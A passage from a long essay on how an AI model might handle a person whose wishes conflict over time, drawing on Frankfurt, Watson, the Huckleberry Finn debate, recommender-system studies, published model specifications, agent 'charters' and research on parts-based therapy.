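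Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, adds that a desire gives someone no reason to act if she rejects it. He imagines a father who feels a sudden impulse to kill the son he loves. The father has no reason at all to act on the impulse, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. If Frankfurt is right, an AI that gives some weight to everything a person wants makes a mistake, and Armstrong's method would avoid that mistake only if a meta-preference reduced the impulse's weight to zero. But Ana doesn't reject videos in this way. Even at nine she would probably admit that the series is good and that missing an episode is a small loss.

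Frankfurt also came to think that a desire can be someone's own if she only accepts it, perhaps with weary resignation, without approving of it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Identification* likewise distinguishes acceptance from endorsement. If Ana has stopped fighting her late nights and accepts that this is how she is, her wish to watch counts as fully hers, though she wouldn't endorse it on reflection. So Frankfurt's later view gives less support than his early one to an AI that serves only what people endorse.

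### Are they only more desires?

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that second-order desires are just desires. Adding them to a conflict increases the number of competing desires but doesn't explain why any of them should prevail. Someone might not care which of his second-order desires prevails, just as the second addict doesn't care about his first-order ones. Appealing to third-order desires would raise the same problem.

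Frankfurt anticipated this objection and argued that a decisive commitment ends the series. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work doesn't need to ask whether he wants to want that. Watson thought it arbitrary to stop there. He added that if commitment is what matters, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, such as going to bed, and the levels of desire are unnecessary. Frankfurt had also conceded that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, so Ana's wish to want sleep could come from a passing mood.

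Watson bases his own account on the difference between desiring something and valuing it. A woman may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby without thinking there is anything good about doing so. Roughly, a person's values are the aims and principles she would describe as part of a good life when she is calm and honest. People usually ask which action is most worth doing, and only then want to be moved by the desire to do it. On this account, reflection has authority because it is a judgement about what is good.

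This better explains why people listen to the Ana who set the block. She can point to the meeting and to how she feels after five hours' sleep. But Watson warns that upbringing can leave people with attitudes that sound like values. For example, someone may feel that divorce is wicked while seeing no reason to stay married. If Ana's rule only repeats what her parents said about lazy people and television, her own judgement might favour the videos. So an assistant couldn't identify her values just by listening for moral language.

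### Making up one's mind

Frankfurt replied to Watson in 1987 by comparing the evaluation of desires to checking a sum, as Peeters (2016) describes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. A person can always check a sum again, but stopping isn't arbitrary if her results agree and she expects no disagreement. Similarly, she can stop evaluating her desires once she finds no remaining conflict. Frankfurt called this wholeheartedness. In 1992 he described it as satisfaction, a state in which a person has no tendency to change her condition.

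But a sum has a right answer no matter how confident anyone feels about it. Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt’s concept of identification*, imagines a man who has no doubts about his decision but whose only reason for it is that he feels like it. He is wholehearted, yet his decision is still arbitrary. The test can also support conflicting instructions, as it would if Ana had no doubts when she set the block and none when she asked to lift it the same day.

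According to Chen, Frankfurt thought scheduling is enough to resolve some conflicts, as when someone wants to see a film and play football and can do one after the other. The assistant could suggest keeping Friday nights for the series. That might help over a week, but it doesn't settle whether to lift the block on a Tuesday.

Being wholehearted may not even be good for people. The philosopher David Velleman discussed Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. As Peeters explains, Velleman thought the man became ill because he tried to disown his hatred, which resembles what Frankfurt recommends. Frankfurt answered that people can reject a desire without hiding it from themselves. *In Defense of Ambivalence*, by Feldman and Hazlett, argues that ambivalence can sometimes contribute to wellbeing. If so, an assistant shouldn't assume that Ana would be better off without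 her doubts.

### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Someone's considered judgement can also be worse than the feelings it is meant to control. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck grew up among slave owners and has never questioned their morality. As Jim nears freedom, Huck's conscience tells him that he is wronging Miss Watson, who owns Jim. He decides to turn Jim in and paddles towards the shore. Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaway slaves ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck says he is white. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

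Bennett points out that all Huck's arguments were for betraying Jim, and that Huck had only a feeling against it. An AI that served what Huck endorsed on reflection would have reported Jim to the slave hunters.

One answer is that no AI should help to enslave someone, whatever its user wants. That protects Jim, but it leaves open which of Huck's attitudes shows what he really cares about. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks that Huck had come to see Jim as a person during their journey, without putting this into words. He therefore acted for a good reason even though he thought he was doing wrong. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes a passage in which she claims more generally that people are sometimes more rational when they act against their better judgement. In *Praise, blame and the whole self* (1999), Arpaly and Schroeder argue that praise and blame should depend on how deep someone's motives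 are and how well they fit with the rest of her personality, without giving her reflective part special standing.

Something similar could happen to Ana. Suppose her brother has just lost his job and asks her at 11:30 to watch an episode with him over the phone. She tells the assistant that she is being weak again, but she is actually responding to how miserable he sounds. If the assistant kept the block on because she had thought carefully about it that morning, it would be enforcing the worse of her two judgements.

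Feelings can mislead people too. Bennett's example is a mother who can't bear to hand her sick, frightened child to a doctor. His example of someone misled by principle is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler treated mass murder as a painful duty and praised his men for carrying it out while remaining "decent fellows". Bennett advises people to check their principles against their sympathies without always giving in to those sympathies.

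Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, thinks the novel doesn't support Bennett or Arpaly. Near the end, after slave hunters capture Jim, Huck joins Tom Sawyer in dragging out the rescue for three weeks to make it more of an adventure. The boys fill Jim's cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food, and he damages his teeth on it. Huck shows no sympathy. He had earlier decided to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever was easiest at the time. Clarke concludes that people need conscious moral thought to overcome bad assumptions.

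On Clarke's reading, Huck's case is weak support for trusting feeling, but that doesn't vindicate the conscience that told him to betray his friend. A better test may be how much a judgement takes into account. *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) argues that someone can rationally hold two best judgements at once, one more comprehensive than the other. Ana might think at 11:30 that watching is best for this evening and that sleep is best for her week. The second judgement covers more, which is a reason to follow it whether or not it is second-order. The same test counts against Huck's conscience, which took account of Miss Watson's property but not Jim's interests. It also counts against Ana's morning rule on the night her brother calls, because she didn't know about his job when she made it.

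### Whose side should a helper take?

Schelling opened his lecture on self-command with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost his leg, and three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith burns the wound closed with a hot iron. Ahab begs them not to. Hardly anyone doubts that the sailors are right, and Ahab would presumably thank them later, but by then he would no longer be in pain. The selves who discuss such cases are usually calm and don't have to suffer, which biases them in favor of the reflective part. Schelling noticed this bias in himself when he wrote about people who won't get out of bed.

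Psychiatry has a formal version of the problem. In a self-binding directive, someone with an episodic illness such as bipolar disorder asks in advance for treatment that she expects to refuse when ill. She might list early signs of mania and ask doctors to admit her to hospital when those signs appear, even if she objects. Dutch law provides for such documents.

Gergel and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed written answers from 565 people in the UK who reported having the condition. Self-binding directives were supported by 82%, and of those, 89% said that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. The 12% who rejected directives gave different reasons. Some had practical worries, some thought directives could violate their human rights, and some said their thinking during episodes was valid.

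Directives would affect these people, so their support matters. But the survey doesn't show what they would say while doctors were admitting them against their will.

The results also don't carry over easily to Ana. Most supporters described a clear change in how they thought. At 11:30 Ana is tired and tempted, but she knows what time it is and what the next day will be like. Doctors can also examine a patient before anyone acts on her directive, while the assistant has only Ana's messages and a record of her evenings. The assistant could still borrow the practice of naming the signs in advance. For example, Ana might say that the block should be harder to lift after two late nights in a row, and easy to lift if her brother calls.

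### The rational agent inside

Economists face the same choice when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. If someone's choices depend on the time of day or the order of a menu, economists can't assume that what she chose was best for her.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 to rely only on choices that don't conflict. In their ranking, one option is better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose Ana can sleep, watch a series she loves or watch one that bores her. She picks sleep in the morning and the good series at night, but never picks the boring one when she could have either of the others. Bernheim and Rangel would rank the boring series last and leave the other two unranked against each other. An assistant that used their method could steer her away from the boring series, but it would have no basis for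 deciding whether to block the good one at night.

They allow economists to exclude some choices, for example when there is evidence that a person misunderstood her options. The assistant would put sleep first if it excluded the choices Ana made at night, and the good series first if it excluded those she made in the morning. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that preferences can't determine which conditions to exclude. Whoever decides this needs a view about what is good for people. Excluding Ana's choice is easy to defend if her clock is an hour slow, because she is wrong about the time. It is much harder to defend if the only objection is that she chose late at night.

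Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argued more broadly in 2016 that many behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to work out what the agent wants by removing the errors the shell introduces. Infante and colleagues saw no good evidence that such an agent exists. They discuss a man in a cafeteria who takes cake when it is at the front of the display and fruit when it isn't. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he might still find the cake more appealing when it was at the front, without having made any mistake in reasoning.

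The same is true of Ana. If the assistant imagined her at 11:30 with every error corrected, the imagined Ana would know exactly how tired she would be the next day, but she might still want the episode. Logic can't determine how many minutes of sleep a good episode is worth, so correcting her mistakes may leave the original conflict in place. Proposals to serve what people "really" want often assume that correcting mistakes would resolve such conflicts.

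### Other ways to choose

If neither reflection nor consistent choice settles the matter, the assistant needs some other rule. Here is what six of them would have it do at 11:30:

| Rule | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Approval before and after | Keeps the block on most nights |
| Approval by the other parts | Gets no answer, because the parts tie |
| Unanimity | Leaves the block as it is |
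| Good conditions for deciding | Follows the instruction she gave with a clearer head |
| A wiser self | Depends on which wiser self it imagines |
| Norms of a good assistant | Follows what she arranged with it for such nights |

An assistant could do something only if Ana wants it beforehand and would be glad of it later. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because both approvals come from the morning Ana. She wants the block at nine and is usually glad the next morning if it held, but the assistant never consults the night-time Ana. Later approval can also result from what the assistant did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's preferences adapt to what is available. After a year without videos, Ana might say she doesn't miss them, but she might say the same about her piano if the assistant had taken that away.

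The assistant could instead ask how each part's success would affect the others. The three parts that produced a voting cycle earlier would tie, because each part's favourite is second choice for one of the others and last choice for the other. When this rule does give an answer, the result can be cruel. Watson describes a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil. If most of his parts had absorbed that belief, the assistant would help them suppress the part that has the desires. That part would lose because the others outnumbered it, which doesn't show that anything was wrong with the desires.

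Requiring unanimity protects the unpopular part by giving every part a veto, but when the parts disagree, the default stands, as it did with Sarah and Jamie's prescription. Ana's fun part could veto a block that she had to renew every evening, but it couldn't lift one already in place.

A more promising rule is to judge a decision by the conditions under which someone made it, such as whether she was sober, rested, well informed and free from pressure. Watson observes that some desires colour a person's judgement only while she has them. If Ana thinks the next episode is worth losing sleep for only when its thumbnail is in front of her, that is a reason to discount what she thinks then. The rule can also favour the later request, as it would if she had set the block in a panic after her manager criticised her and asked to lift it on a quiet Saturday night.

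But calm people can miss things too. Watson also points out that some activities are valuable only to someone with an appetite for them. A person who had never been hungry would struggle to see the point of a good dinner. At nine in the morning Ana has no appetite for the episode, which is why she is calm but also why she may underrate it. If her answers were averaged over time, as Armstrong considered, somebody would still have to decide how much each one counts.

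Extrapolation means estimating what Ana would want if she knew more and had thought for longer, so that the assistant doesn't rely on her present moods. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this can work when people are learning facts or finding out what they like. They doubt that it covers real changes in values, because someone who comes to care about different things isn't necessarily better informed than before. A wiser Ana might have given up the series, or she might have given up the job that makes her get up at seven. The assistant has no neutral way to choose between these two versions of her.

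Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather start from the assistant's role than from Ana's preferences. People already have ideas about what a good assistant does. It admits that it may be wrong about what Ana wants and doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. It helps her decide with good information and leaves the decision to her. It also understands that her values can matter more than her latest request, and lets those values change without manipulating them.

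These norms can conflict at 11:30. Respect for Ana's decision suggests lifting the block, while concern for her values may suggest keeping it. The assistant could prepare for this by asking her on a Sunday afternoon what it should do when she changes her mind at night. Suppose she chooses a 15-minute delay, with an exception for her brother. On Tuesday the assistant shows her the note she wrote on Sunday, waits 15 minutes and then does what she asks. If she complains about the delay every night, the assistant brings this up the next Sunday, because her complaints are evidence that the arrangement is wrong.

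This is the most workable of the six rules because the assistant doesn't have to discover which Ana is the real one. It still gives the Sunday Ana some power over the Tuesday Ana, who will sometimes go to bed because of the 15-minute wait. The rule also depends on who writes the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the norms to negotiate and agree on them. A company that earns money from every hour of video would have a reason to argue that a good assistant obeys the latest instruction.

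## Whose side do today's AI systems take?

Companies that earn money from video already run software that chooses between Ana's parts every night. Her app offers what it predicts she will watch. Most of its data comes from late evenings, when she uses it, so it has hardly any record of what she wants at nine in the morning. Twitter's ranking algorithm used similar signals in April 2023. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that the algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether someone would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. Ranking by engagement treats what people do on a platform as evidence of what they want from it.

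### When longer sessions mislead

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that giving users more of what they consume can serve them badly, even if a platform cares only about making them happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

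In their model, each user has an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". She looks at one item after another. Each is worth v on average to system 2, and costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But each item also has a probability p of hooking system 1, in which case she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". On average, a session has this length and this net value to system 2:

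items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items system 2 wanted and the second covers those that came after it had had enough. If the net value would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all. Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1:

| Content | Items per session | Net value to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Not moreish (p = 0, q = 0.8) | 5 | 5 |
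| Moreish (p = 0.8, q = 0.8) | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer (p = 0, q = 8/9) | 9 | 9 |
| Extremely moreish (p = 0.9, q = 0.8) | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees how many items she watches but not what they are worth to her, so it can't distinguish the session worth 1 from the session worth 9. If it keeps making its content more moreish and changes nothing else, sessions get longer until p reaches 5/6. At that point she watches ten items and gets no net value from them, and if p rises any further, she quits. This may be why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

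Moreish content isn't always bad for her. Suppose it is also more enjoyable, so that v is 2 + 0.8p. She then does best when p is 0.5, which gives her six items with a net value of 6. A platform that removed all moreish content would make her slightly worse off.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show, that system 2 should decide what counts as a good evening. System 1 also gets something from each item, but they leave this out of the user's welfare because they take system 2's preferences to be her actual ones. Their result therefore shows how a platform can fail the reflective part of a user. Anyone who thinks the night-time Ana's preferences count in their own right would need a different measure of welfare.

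Some evidence suggests that people do drift in this way. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 34,000 smartphone screenshots, in which about 60% of sessions strayed from the user's original purpose. Users regretted those sessions most. But regret is a judgement people make afterwards, so it too comes from the part that looks back.

### What users said about their own feeds

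Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with what people said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user, they collected the top ten tweets from the personalised timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

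The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings normally vary. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24) than the most recent tweets, and they made readers feel worse about those opponents (0.17). Participants wanted the algorithm's choices slightly more overall (0.06), but they wanted its political tweets less than the recent ones (0.18). The audit therefore found a clear conflict between engagement and stated wishes for political tweets, but hardly any for tweets in general.

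Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline of the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it had fewer tweets by the reader's opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. If Ana's reflective part chose her feed, she might have a calmer evening but a more one-sided view of politics.

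That result may depend on the choice of tweets. The simulation used only about 20 tweets per person, and half of those came from Twitter's engagement ranking. People might welcome polite tweets from their opponents if more were available. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Recommending what people wish they wanted

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested real recommendations. They asked 898 people how much they would actually want to read various news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train one algorithm to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each received one recommendation, chosen by one of the algorithms or at random.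 All of them read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to.

For 2,504 participants, the two algorithms would have recommended different articles. Their results were as follows, with ratings on a seven-point scale:

| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards | 3.20 | 3.91 |
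| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Each algorithm did better by the standards of the part it served. People got more enjoyment from the articles they actually wanted, and felt better off after reading the ones they ideally wanted. The paper's title describes only the second result as making users better off. But people may call an article ideal partly because it is respectable. For example, the ideal-preference algorithm tended to recommend personal finance tips over a paternity scandal.

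Participants would have paid about 19% more for recommendations based on their ideals, so a company might be able to afford the lost clicks. But one article can't show whether people would keep using such a service for months. Ana, for example, might close an app full of worthy documentaries at 11:30 and open one that showed her the next episode.

### What developers tell their models

Chatbots can take account of what people say as well as what they click, and some developers have published documents describing how their models should do this. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They ask Claude to consider a user's immediate desires, the goals behind them, her long-term flourishing and her right to make decisions about her own life. They criticise technology that serves people's short-term interest at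 long-term cost, and accept a user's reliance on Claude if she would endorse it on reflection.

Those considerations conflict at 11:30, as the norms of a good assistant did. Askell and colleagues leave the balance to Claude's judgement, but one of their examples suggests an answer. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns and should then try to fix it the user's way. By analogy, Claude would mention tomorrow's meeting and then lift the block.

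Another passage seems to favour the morning instruction. It tells Claude to be more careful with instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than with those that make it more cautious. By that standard, lifting a block seems to need more care than setting one. But the passage's example concerns messages that may not come from the person they claim to, and nobody doubts that Ana sent both of hers.

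OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces five underlying values, starting with faithfulness to human intent, and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants. A model that follows this subsection should therefore count Ana's morning request as evidence at 11:30, even if it obeys her later one.

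Another of the five values is human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which the AI should strengthen. Ana used that ability when she set the block, and she uses it again when she changes her mind. The Spec's chain of command alone doesn't settle which instruction to follow. It ranks OpenAI's boundaries above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users', but both of Ana's instructions come from the same user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

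Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, emphasizes human control instead. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence, and that Microsoft wants it to guide models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts. Human control is a good principle when a machine and a person disagree, but it doesn't settle which instruction an assistant should follow when Ana disagrees with herself, because a human is in control either way.

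### Agents that spend money and send messages

Which part of a person an assistant serves matters more when it can act outside the conversation. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can spend money and send messages for their users. Suppose Ana has told hers to wait until the next day before spending more than $50. At 11:30 p.m. she tells it to buy a $90 streaming pass immediately and to email her manager that she will miss the morning meeting. If it does both, she can reinstate the spending rule the next day but can't unsend the email.

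The latest instruction is usually the right one to follow. If Ana asks for a table for four and then for five, she has corrected herself, and the agent should book for five. Her spending rule is different because she made it for moments like this one, when she wants to break it. To tell the two cases apart, the agent has to remember why she gave the earlier instruction as well as the instruction itself.

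In *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, an MIT working paper from August 2026, Schrage argues that agents seldom make this distinction and, unless someone arranges otherwise, side with whichever self is typing. His main example is a chief financial officer who clears 17 of an agent's recommendations after midnight, approving nearly all of them so that she can go to bed. The agent faithfully serves the exhausted self that wants an empty queue over the self that set the company's priorities. Schrage presents this as the default for current systems but doesn't compare how particular products handle a reversed rule.

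He borrows the idea of competing selves from Schelling and proposes several ways to make the agent's choice explicit. The user first writes a charter listing what the agent may do alone, what it should question and when it must ask. A log then records her commitments and each time she overrides one. Suppose the officer has required the agent to flag any contract renewal that raises the price by more than 5%, and at 11 p.m. she tells it to push one through anyway. The agent records the conflict and shows it to her before obeying or refusing.

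For important decisions, Schrage adds "reflective escrow", in which the agent finishes the work but withholds the result until the user submits a revised request. The revision has to change an assumption, a constraint, a trade-off or the user's idea of success, not just the wording. If Ana says that her manager has cancelled the meeting, the agent has a new reason to lift the block. It has no new reason if she says only that she really wants the next episode, because all that has changed since the morning is which self is asking.

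This is a sensible way to separate a change of mind from a lapse, but a tired person can invent a new assumption in seconds, as Ana does when she says she won't be able to sleep anyway. If the agent checked such claims, it would be judging her reasons as well as asking for them. And when it points out the conflict to her, the night-time Ana has to settle it.

Schrage says that no sovereign self stands above the others. He gives the charter authority because the person wrote it after reflection and at a distance from temptation. This resembles the rule of trusting decisions made under good conditions, and it has the same weakness, because a calm person may underrate what isn't tempting her at the time.

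### Has anyone tested this?

Schrage acknowledges that he uses the vocabulary of game theory without its mathematics, and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, which published a summary of the paper, calls his approach theoretical. The lack of a mathematical model matters because Ana would adapt to the charter. She might learn to ask for exceptions at 10:45, before the rule applies, or stop using the agent and fetch her laptop. Kleinberg and colleagues' model at least predicts when a user will stop using a system.

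He proposes measuring deference and drift. An officer who revises one of 17 recommendations defers to the agent 94% of the time, and her drift is how often the actions in the log depart from her plans. He predicts that over the next decade, people who let agents bypass their deliberation will increasingly differ from people who examine these gaps. But if he uses deference and drift both to define the two groups and to measure the difference between them, the prediction will be hard to refute. A better test would assign charters to some users at random and compare them with the other users months later on a separate outcome, such as whether they still stood by what they had bought.

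The closest experiments have tested only pieces of the idea. In *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025), ten people tried three sets of controls for their feeds on the social network Bluesky. Their experiences depended more on whether they could check and repair the results than on how much they could control. This mildly supports keeping a visible log, though the study was tiny and nobody in it was trying to hold a later self to a rule. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes a system that lets YouTube users switch between a "Focus" interface, which hides the homepage recommendations, and an "Explore" interface, which puts recommendations first and makes search less prominent. Its designers expected this choice to increase people's sense of agency. The system would help Ana when she knows what she came for, but at 11:30 she could switch to Explore.

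The MIT summary also mentions research by Renee Gosline in which well-placed friction improved the results of people's work with AI with little loss of efficiency. Schrage compares his escrow to a feature Anthropic released in July 2026 that helps people see what they have used Claude for, although escrow would delay what they are about to do.

### Is it paternalistic?

Critics could object that an agent shouldn't second-guess an adult about her own evening. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a related argument that if the company trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be ruling on morality at a very broad level. A company that decided which of Ana's wishes were good for her would have similar power over her.

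I think the objection is strong against an agent that decides for itself what is good for Ana, and weaker against one that applies a rule she wrote. If she asked for a day's delay on large purchases, the agent that makes her wait is following her instructions. An agent that obeys her latest message isn't neutral either, because it overrides the only instruction she gave about moments like this. But a rule she wrote can become oppressive if she can't get out of it, so she needs a way to change it that takes some time and always works.

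Feeds are harder to defend in this way because users rarely write rules for them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 social media users. Four of them aimed to reduce political polarisation, a goal the researchers chose. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own account, reports a change of 0.03 standard deviations and no effects in the surveys shown in people's feeds. The participants had consented. A platform that did the same to everyone would be serving society, perhaps rightly, but it couldn't claim to take the side of any part of Ana.

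Khambatta and colleagues propose a compromise in which software learns each person's own ideals. They also suggest letting people set how often they see each kind of content. This avoids imposing a company's view of the good life on everyone, but it still gives the company a detailed record of the gap between what Ana wishes she wanted and what she can't resist. Schrage's log would contain the same information. An honest assistant could use it to help her keep her rules, but it could also show an advertiser the hour when she is most likely to break them.

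Schrage wants employees to write their own charters, and would let employers check only that a charter exists, that the employee agreed to it and that departures from it are visible. Most people will probably accept whatever settings an agent comes with, so its developer will choose for them. Asking every new user what she wants would help, but the answer depends on when the agent asks. If Ana installs the agent at 11:30 at night, the self who wants the next episode will write the charter.

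## Should an AI help a divided person become more unified?

A charter would be easier to write if Ana wanted the same thing at 9 a.m. and 11:30 p.m. Her assistant could try to help her become that consistent instead of choosing between her instructions.

Kulveit thought that, other things being equal, it is safer to align AI with people who are already aligned with themselves. An AI can influence a divided person by the questions it chooses to ask her. If she is torn over a decision, she may also neither approve nor disapprove, and an AI that learns only from what she does will detect her inaction but not the conflict behind it.

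But Kulveit listed this as a subject for research on people, and didn't propose that an AI do the unifying. He also warned that if someone copied a person's motives into a system and then put it under pressure to behave consistently, one motive might dominate and eliminate the others, leaving the system with one clear set of preferences that weren't the person's.

### How parts come to agree

Sotala uses "integration" for anything that resolves a conflict between parts. In his account, when something enters consciousness, many of the brain's systems work on it at once, so beliefs that had been kept apart can correct each other. The brain can't compare every belief with every other. It mostly tries to reconcile beliefs when it notices a contradiction, and noticing one is often not enough to resolve it.

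Sotala gives the example of Walter, a patient in a book on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to examine unhelpful thoughts. Walter judged himself harshly. His therapist asked whether he would say the same to a friend, and he said no, but this didn't make him feel better. Walter then had to work out how he would persuade the friend that such a judgement was irrational, and the arguments he came up with convinced him too. In Sotala's view, the part that condemned Walter finally had to deal with what he already knew about judging other people fairly.

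Ana's assistant could try something similar. At 11:30 it might ask what she would tell her brother if he stayed up every night and was exhausted at work. In the morning it might ask what she would tell him if he never let himself relax. Sotala accepts that Walter could equally well be one agent with conflicting beliefs, so the method doesn't depend on Ana having several agents in her head.

Parts may also resist integration, sometimes for good reason. Suppose someone believes she has no good reason to drop a friend, and a part of her that values the friend won't let her re-examine that belief. A therapist might reassure this part that learning the truth would only give her the option of leaving. Sotala points out that this can be false. If her other parts already want to leave and the belief is all that holds them back, re-examining it will end the friendship.

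### Therapy that works with parts

Patients in Internal Family Systems therapy talk to their parts and try to understand what each one is protecting, so trials of the therapy are the closest thing to a test of Sotala's account. In *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*, Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 60 people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) to a programme based on the therapy or to a nature-based stress-reduction programme. Both offered 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. Symptoms fell significantly in both groups, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Patients in the Internal Family Systems programme attended more sessions and were more satisfied.

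The trial had only 30 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, it gives no evidence that working with parts relieved PTSD better than another programme with the same amount of support. According to the IFS Institute's *New Research Milestone*, the institute's non-profit partner funded the trial, but the researchers worked independently.

An earlier trial had more favourable results but a weaker comparison. Shadick, Sowell and colleagues (2013), in *A randomized controlled trial of an internal family systems-based psychotherapeutic intervention*, gave 39 people with rheumatoid arthritis nine months of the therapy, while 40 others received information by post. A year after treatment ended, the therapy group still reported less joint pain, fewer depressive symptoms and more self-compassion. There was no lasting improvement in anxiety or in disease activity,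 which rheumatologists assessed without knowing who had received the therapy. The lasting benefits were therefore all self-reported, and nine months of attention might have produced them. Richard Schwartz, who created the therapy, was one of the researchers.

The other studies are smaller or have no comparison group. *The Efficacy of Internal Family Systems Therapy in the Treatment of Depression* was a pilot study with 37 college women. Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues (2025), in *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention*, treated ten people with both PTSD and substance use disorder. Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues (November 2026), in *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress*, reported on 30 patients in the PTSD programme. Symptoms fell, and fell more in patients who became more compassionate towards themselves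 and better at stepping back from their thoughts. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have improved without the treatment.

This research mostly measures symptoms, mood and pain. A patient could feel much better while her parts still disagreed, so even a large improvement wouldn't show that integration had caused it.

Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024), in *Internal Family Systems*, think the therapy has spread faster than the evidence for it. In April 2024 they counted 45,764 therapists in an online directory who mentioned it. They point out that existing studies excluded people with psychosis, and worry that encouraging someone with a weak grip on reality to split herself into parts could make her worse. They base this on their clinical work and have no figures for how often it happens. Ally and colleagues recorded no adverse events in their 30 patients,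 but a rare harm might not show up in a group that small.

The most alarming account concerns false memories. Psychotherapy Networker's *How the False Memory Debate Rewrote the Rules of Practice* summarises a magazine story about a teenager who, after four months in a residential clinic for an eating disorder, accused her father and his friends of having sexually assaulted her since she was four. At a later court hearing, she seemed to act out parts she called managers, firefighters and protectors. The IFS Institute's *Response to New York Magazine Article* answered that the conduct alleged at the clinic went against the principles of IFS therapy, which doesn't treat recovered memories as fact without corroboration. One disputed case can't show that the therapy creates false memories, but it does show the harm that could follow if asking a distressed person what her parts remember led to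 a false accusation.

### Fusing identities or helping them cooperate

Therapists who treat dissociative identity disorder (DID) disagree about what integration should achieve. In the traditional treatment, patients first make their lives safer and help their identities cooperate, then work through traumatic memories, and finally try to merge the identities. If merging isn't possible or desirable, they aim for a stable inner world instead.

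Bachrach and Huntjens found that this treatment has at most small effects on dissociation. In the largest study, which had no comparison group, the average score of 226 patients with DID or a related disorder fell from 35.4 to 28.8 on a standard dissociation scale over 30 months. Patients in the final phase, when merging is supposed to happen, showed no significant improvement in dissociation, although they had been with their current therapist for about 8.4 years on average. Two randomised trials included 350 patients in total, not all of whom had DID. One tested adding group sessions to ordinary therapy, and the other tested adding an online course. Neither addition reduced dissociation more than ordinary therapy alone.

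Newer treatments have tried other ways of dealing with the identities:

| Treatment | What happens to the identities | Patients | Result at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
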